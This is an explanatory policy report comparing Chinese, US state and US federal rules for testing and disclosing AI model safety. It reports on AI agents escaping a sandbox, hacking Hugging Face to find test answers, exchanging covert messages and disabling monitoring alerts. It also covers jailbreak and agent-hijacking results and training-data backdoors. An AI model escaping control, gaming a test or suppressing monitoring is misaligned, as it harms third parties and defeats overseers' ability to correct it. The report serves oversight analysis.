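Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

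Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration with local offices, which is open to companies that build directly on a model someone else has filed. A small company can therefore rely partly on the assessment of the underlying model. Every application must display the name of its model and a filing or registration number. Customers can use these details to check that a service has been through the process, but not to find out how well it scored.

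### How the test works

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every type:

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
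| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical answers | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It should update the question bank at least once a month.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the model's answers. They draw at least 1,000 more and have software judge the answers, using keywords or a classification model. In both samples, at least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them.

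Testers also check what the model refuses to answer. The company writes one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

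Here is how two invented services might do:

| | Pass mark | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 970 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 945 | 980 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 285 of 300 | 290 | 298 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | At most 15 of 300 | 9 | 24 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

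Service B gives fewer bad answers than Service A but fails because it refuses 8% of harmless questions.

The pass marks are averages across subjects, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. If a company includes only the minimum number of questions on promoting terrorism (50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse), a typical sample will contain about 25 of them among its 1,000 content questions and 12 among its 300 refusal questions. A model that gets all of these wrong loses only 2.5 percentage points on content and four on refusals, so it can still pass both tests if it does well on other subjects.

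The standard also bars companies from using a training data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a Chinese legal category for undesirable but not necessarily illegal material. People then check at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must be acceptable.

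### What the test leaves out

The word *anquan* in the standard's Chinese title can mean either safety or security. Its drafters chose "security" for their own English title, but the translators at CSET mostly used "safety" because the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

The standard does not require testers to disguise their questions or change them until the model produces an unsafe answer, as adaptive attackers do. The company also knows the questions in advance. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then retesting it. It does not require companies to keep that bank separate from the one used for the assessment, so a company could train its model on the assessment questions.

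Under the standard, companies must monitor what users enter for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and must regularly check their models for backdoors. Assessors verify this by reading the company's plans and records, and are not asked to attack the service. The checks on training data are also unlikely to catch poisoning. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and they made up such a small share of the training text that a random sample of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss them. The software check might include some of the poisoned documents, but it screens for prohibited content, which does not include a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

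Agent hijacking is CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The pass marks cannot measure resistance to hijacking because they apply to answers, not to what an agent does with a user's email or files. The standard also requires companies to separate the systems that train a model from those that run it. This may make the weights harder to reach, but the standard includes no test of whether an intruder could steal them.

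Other Chinese rules cover some of these matters. The standard refers companies to GB/T 45652 for the security of training data and to GB/T 45674 for data labelling. TC260-003 also directed providers to follow China's general laws and standards on cybersecurity and data security, which are a more natural place for rules on protecting a company's servers.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with malware or biological weapons, although broad risks such as endangering national security could cover both. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to these dangers but set no test for them, and the national standard omits that instruction.

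AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the national standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also benefit from pass marks that their own models can meet. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because developers in China compete fiercely and release new models rapidly.

### How well Chinese models resist attacks

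In an early test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts, and the model blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported. Because they tried only 50 prompts, the true share it would block could be as high as about 6%.

In September 2025, CAISI published a broader evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four US models, using 19 benchmarks that covered capabilities as well as security. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

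CAISI also tried to hijack agents built on these models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on the leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since 12% against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 5%.

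GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make models carry out four harmful tasks. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other downloadable models did, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack.

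GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber attacks, even when a public jailbreak was used. But it never refused in ten CAISI tasks that involved writing working exploits for known software flaws and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, which testing with prompts cannot measure.

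Results for other recent Chinese models were worse. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

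Chinese developers publish little that could confirm or challenge these results. Z.ai reported no results for agent security or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. In a commentary for Just Security, a former US State Department official argues that Chinese developers do not evaluate their models rigorously or document them well, but calls US government testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results languished inside the government.

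### CAISI's position

CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is China's main rival in AI. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". A Republican congressman hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

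This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI designs its tests, but the numbers may still be right. CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking, and Cisco and FAR.AI also found DeepSeek models easy to jailbreak.

One choice in the test design favours the US models. In 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers without extra safeguards, while the US models had their developers' additional filters switched on. It had also run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights in 2025, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. This is a fair test for a company that wants to run a downloaded model itself, but the results are less applicable to DeepSeek's public chatbot in China, where the standard requires the provider to screen user input.

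### Did the assessment make a difference?

CAISI's results do not show whether China's assessment worked. DeepSeek's models might have been even easier to attack without it. US and Chinese developers also differ in money, computing power, experience with attack tests and willingness to release weights, so the gap between their models could have many causes. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models in the same evaluation, but the same rules cover public services from all their developers, so something other than the rules must explain at least that difference.

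The results suggest that the pass marks are a poor guide to resistance against attack. Researchers could check this by asking a range of filed services questions like those in the standard, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. If services that do equally well on the plain questions differ widely under attack, customers can learn little about security from a pass. This test would still not measure the effect of the rule itself.

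### Legal changes in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI explicitly for the first time. It commits the state to stronger monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks and raises fines for serious security failures, but it does not set tests for AI models.

China still has no single national AI law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and AI that imitates human companions, alongside the measures on generative AI. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced it would speed up work on a comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

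The government also plans safety standards that cover AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) links the plan to concern that advanced AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable. The 2023 measures apply only to public services, while the new standards could also cover unreleased models. A developer would then have to protect a model's weights during training, before there is a finished chatbot to test.

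## Disclosure laws for frontier AI developers in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The largest of these companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents to the state. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the other two start a year later. Unlike China's standard, none of these laws sets pass marks that a model must meet. Each developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet its law's reporting threshold.

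### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to study what the state should do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sums up its principles as "trust but verify".

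The state lets developers design their own precautions because they know their models best. It checks on them by making them publish those precautions, protecting employees who report problems, encouraging outside evaluation and collecting incident reports. Suppose a developer promises that an outside company will test its defences against theft before every release. A journalist can look for that test in the next release report, an employee who knows it never took place can tell the attorney general, and the attorney general can seek a fine. These checks work only if the promise is specific enough for someone to notice when the developer breaks it.

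Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies would not disclose enough voluntarily. They found "systemic opacity in key areas" and wrote that the public lacks information on subjects including security practices and pre-release testing. They did not endorse a particular bill, but California enacted one along these lines three months later.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year.

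The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law therefore does not cover an agent that leaks a shop's customer records after a prompt injection.

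A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. SB 53 does not specify how strong that protection must be, but the developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any significant change within 30 days, with reasons.

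When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

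Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine a company of that size up to €15 million.

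SB 53 also forbids developers to silence or punish employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, critics object that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices that anyone could copy a model's weights may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but it is little help to those who report a danger that breaks no law.

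### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further on security. It requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). In California, a company could in principle comply by accurately describing weak protection and then providing it. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An auditor can examine systems that the public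 will never see, although the Gujarat trial suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how either works in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts them, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

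### The first frameworks

Developers' published policies vary in how precisely they describe security. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommends RAND security levels for particular dangerous abilities, with stronger protection for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its more dangerous models was meant to stop most criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Naming a class of attacker is more informative than promising "appropriate" security, but readers still cannot tell whether the defences would stop that attacker unless the developer also publishes the result of a realistic test.

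In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three for each danger. The tier determines which precautions OpenAI must take.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific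 regulations.

That reply does not fully answer the complaint. If OpenAI assessed the models for loss of control under its new framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the results when it released the models. If it did not assess them, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI could argue that it covered the subject elsewhere under another name, but it would still need to explain the missing tiers. California had announced no penalty by early December.

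Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when the July incident happened. In its technical report, OpenAI says it ran these tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no access to the internet, and had switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for much of the activity.

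There had been warning signs. In May, agents running on OpenAI's models began exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages, which nobody had intended. In early July, agents compromised that store and caused an outage. Agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software to escape the sandbox and reach Hugging Face.

The state's later court complaint says about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

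The public learned about the incident in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure or action |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 22 August | News outlets report that OpenAI wants California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, alongside one by the outside evaluator METR |
| September | California's attorney general opens an investigation and serves a subpoena |
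| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

The victim spoke first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) dates Hugging Face's announcement to the week before OpenAI's. OpenAI also notified the EU under the AI Act. In California, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the state said the hack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why:

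| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, causing death or injury | No reported theft of weights or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No: the harm was far below the law's threshold |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Control was lost, but with no reported injury |
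| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguable |

The last category is the hardest to apply. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape, so the exception for tests may not apply. The models also got around a control, but breaking through a technical barrier is not obviously deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen.

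A later OpenAI disclosure fits this category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the company's October report that agents in ordinary internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public cannot check whether OpenAI also reported this to the state.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, when this clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the stricter one.

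New York's legislature passed a similar definition in 2025, but later amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's wording. A similar intrusion in 2027 would therefore probably not trigger New York's 72-hour deadline either. The Illinois reporting duty would help only if it covers incidents that injure nobody. Illinois's yearly audit might be more useful, because an auditor who examined how OpenAI contained its tests could have asked what the company did about the messages in May.

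The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires might also have alerted the state, since they cover models a company uses internally. But the developer writes these summaries, and they describe its assessment of catastrophic risk rather than everything that went wrong. A company that regarded the May messages as a curiosity would have had no reason to include those messages.

California eventually learned more by investigating. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had made only 27 public. The complaint does not show how serious the others were, and some may have been trivial.

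The claims reported in the news rest on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, rather than on SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so 200 violations proved against both would cost $1 million. Court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to surrender profits could matter much more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to its published reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

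OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 after the intrusion. It had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By late August, it wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

On 18 November, California published recommendations that would close much of the gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

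### What companies disclose without being forced to

OpenAI's reports of 26 August contained far more detail than SB 53 would have required even for a reportable incident. But OpenAI published them after its victim had made the break-in public, so they are weak evidence of what companies disclose when nobody else knows about an incident.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

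Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, because its criteria and the group of companies changed between editions. Comparisons between companies within a single edition are more reliable. They suggest that a large developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, and that others choose not to. All three editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for measuring the law's effect. However, the index covers much that SB 53 does not, including training data, so a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

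### Can a company comply by promising little?

Because each company writes its own framework, a careful lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. A developer that commits to a yearly attempt by outside experts to steal its weights could be fined for skipping the test, while one that promises only "industry-standard security" could skip it without breaking a promise. The allegations against OpenAI illustrate the risk of making specific promises, since the Midas Project could notice the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them.

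SB 53 makes it harder for developers to avoid commitments by writing a vague framework. It lists the subjects that a framework must cover and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may also want a detailed framework to reassure customers or to satisfy the EU's code of practice. Even a vague framework is public, so legislators can see which developers have avoided a commitment.

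The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular attack tests into a statute, since they go out of date within months. It is a weaker argument against requiring basic protection of model weights. Limiting who can copy the weights and recording who does will still make sense next year, and a legislature could require both without specifying a technology.

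*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's assessment by Ziosi and colleagues, also supports the approach, but treats SB 53 as a first step, useful mainly for gathering evidence for later laws. It warns that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. By that standard, the July incident exposed a serious fault, because the state's reporting system did not require a report of the kind of event that legislators needed to know about. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

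Their general support for "trust but verify" is not fully independent, because two of them, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the 2025 report that proposed the approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. The newer report discloses these moves. Its criticisms of the current system are more persuasive because they conflict with Singer and Cuéllar's earlier work.

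### Does disclosure help attackers?

A company that publishes which attackers its defences can stop also reveals which attackers could get through, possibly including foreign intelligence services. Incident reports can be more dangerous if they describe a flaw before everyone who uses the same software has fixed it.

Security researchers have long argued that a good defence should work even if the attacker knows how it is built. The legal scholar Peter Swire was more precise in 2004, arguing that secrecy is valuable when an attacker gets few attempts and learns little from each, like an army approaching a hidden minefield, but much less so when an attacker can easily try many times, as with most software.

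By this test, the answer depends on the kind of attack. Anyone can send a public chatbot thousands of jailbreaks, so secrecy about its filters does little to help the developer, as Nasr and colleagues found with one defence. Someone trying to steal model weights has fewer chances, because every attempt risks setting off an alarm or leading to an arrest. Details such as the location of the servers and the names of people with access should therefore stay confidential.

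SB 53 largely allows for this difference by permitting redactions and confidential incident reports. A developer can publish that it defends against organised criminals and that an outside company tested this in March, without describing the network. The larger risk is that companies will redact embarrassing facts in the name of security. The state can check for this only if someone asks for the unredacted version and can judge whether security justified the redactions.

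### Can a state check the answers?

California requires frontier AI developers to report safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which is best known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The office knows how to take urgent calls and coordinate a response, but it may not have staff who can judge whether a model deceived its developer. Without them, it would have to accept the developer's account.

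California has started to address the problem. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works for the emergency office, and Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up the implementation of two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. New York can draw on a financial regulator that has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017.

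Some checks also need little technical skill. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing OpenAI's promises with its release documents, and California's lawyers learned of the 80 incidents by asking OpenAI. But neither method would reveal an incident the company had missed, or show whether a developer's weights would survive a determined attempt to steal them. To check those things, the state would need skilled testers and the power to send them in.

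## Voluntary testing and proposed mandates at the US federal level

The US federal government tests some of the most capable AI models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. President Trump opposes a law that would make such safeguards mandatory. Yet in June 2026 his administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the public market, and OpenAI then limited a release at the government's request. Bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with legal duties, and two proposals would also override state laws such as California's SB 53.

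### CAISI's testing agreements

In September 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The reports would have covered how a company protected its weights and how its models performed in attack tests. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

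Voluntary testing agreements between AI developers and the US government continued under the Trump administration. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation.

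CAISI can test a model's capabilities and security before and after release. Developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights after training the model to stop refusing requests. CAISI cannot fine a developer or block a release, so the developer decides how to respond to a bad result.

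Some test results have led to fixes. In 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a remote computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could take over that computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic also reported that government testers had found a jailbreak that hid harmful requests from its filters, and that it restructured its safeguards in response. The companies chose to publish these two successes, so they do not show how often a finding leads to a fix.

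The public has since learned less about CAISI's work. In late 2024 the institute published evaluations of one model from each company. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

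That order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. One dispute was over how long the government could have access to a model before its release. The May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allowed 30 days.

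According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the government decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks. The developer and the government agree on which partners get early access. A bank with early access could use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its software before criminals can use the model to look for them.

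Officials finished the detailed framework for these tests by the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber attacks. They do not measure how well it resists them, so a model that is poor at hacking would not be flagged even if it followed every instruction hidden in its user's email.

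Little else about the framework is public. When the White House announced that the framework was complete, it did not immediately disclose the metrics or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

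Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that during the 30 days, the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, log all access in detail and limit use by the developer's own staff. These controls could protect the weights while few people outside the company know the model exists. They would also cover internal use, which many rules overlook. But a developer that uses its newest model to write code would lose a month of that work, which is a reason not to volunteer.

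### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

The June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to remove them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

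The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank, a left-leaning critic of the president, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that no published rule limits the government's discretion. In theory, an administration could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

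The timing supports the claim that OpenAI felt pressure, since the government had just shown what it could do to a competitor, but does not prove it, because OpenAI had already been discussing its plans with officials. There is also no public evidence that the 12 days made GPT-5.6 more secure. The government has not said what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything, and the model later took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

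### The Joint Commitment

That break-in and others like it led Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a further agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). Staff responsible for oversight must have enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Independent auditors will assess whether the systems work as intended, and an independent committee of each company's board will review reports on the controls.

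Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House announced no way to enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

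The promise about staff addresses a real problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. However, a company can appoint an oversight team and still overrule it. An outsider could check the promise only if the company had to record each objection and explain why it went ahead.

The three voluntary arrangements compare as follows:

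| | CAISI agreements | June order's framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Capabilities and security | Hacking ability | Company controls and whether systems work as intended |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release | Continuing monitoring, with audits |
| Who does it | CAISI | The government, with NSA benchmarks | Company staff and independent auditors |
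| What the public sees | Some past reports; officials ordered a pause in June | Neither the rules nor the metrics, as of September | The text of the agreement |
| After a bad result | The developer decides | No published rule | No announced penalty |

### Proposed mandates

The bill closest to compulsory government testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, including with simulated attacks. Developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not set a minimum result that models must achieve in the tests.

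Two proposals in the House of Representatives rely on private inspectors instead. The broader one is a discussion draft that covers everything from audits to school curricula, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. It would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The narrower one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most of the regulator's work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe are adequate:

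| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier examines | Compliance with the company's framework, and its adequacy | Adequacy of the framework, governance and risk reduction |
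| How often | Not fixed in the summary | A report at least every six months |
| Who sees the results | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | The same kinds of officials, and the public in redacted form |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
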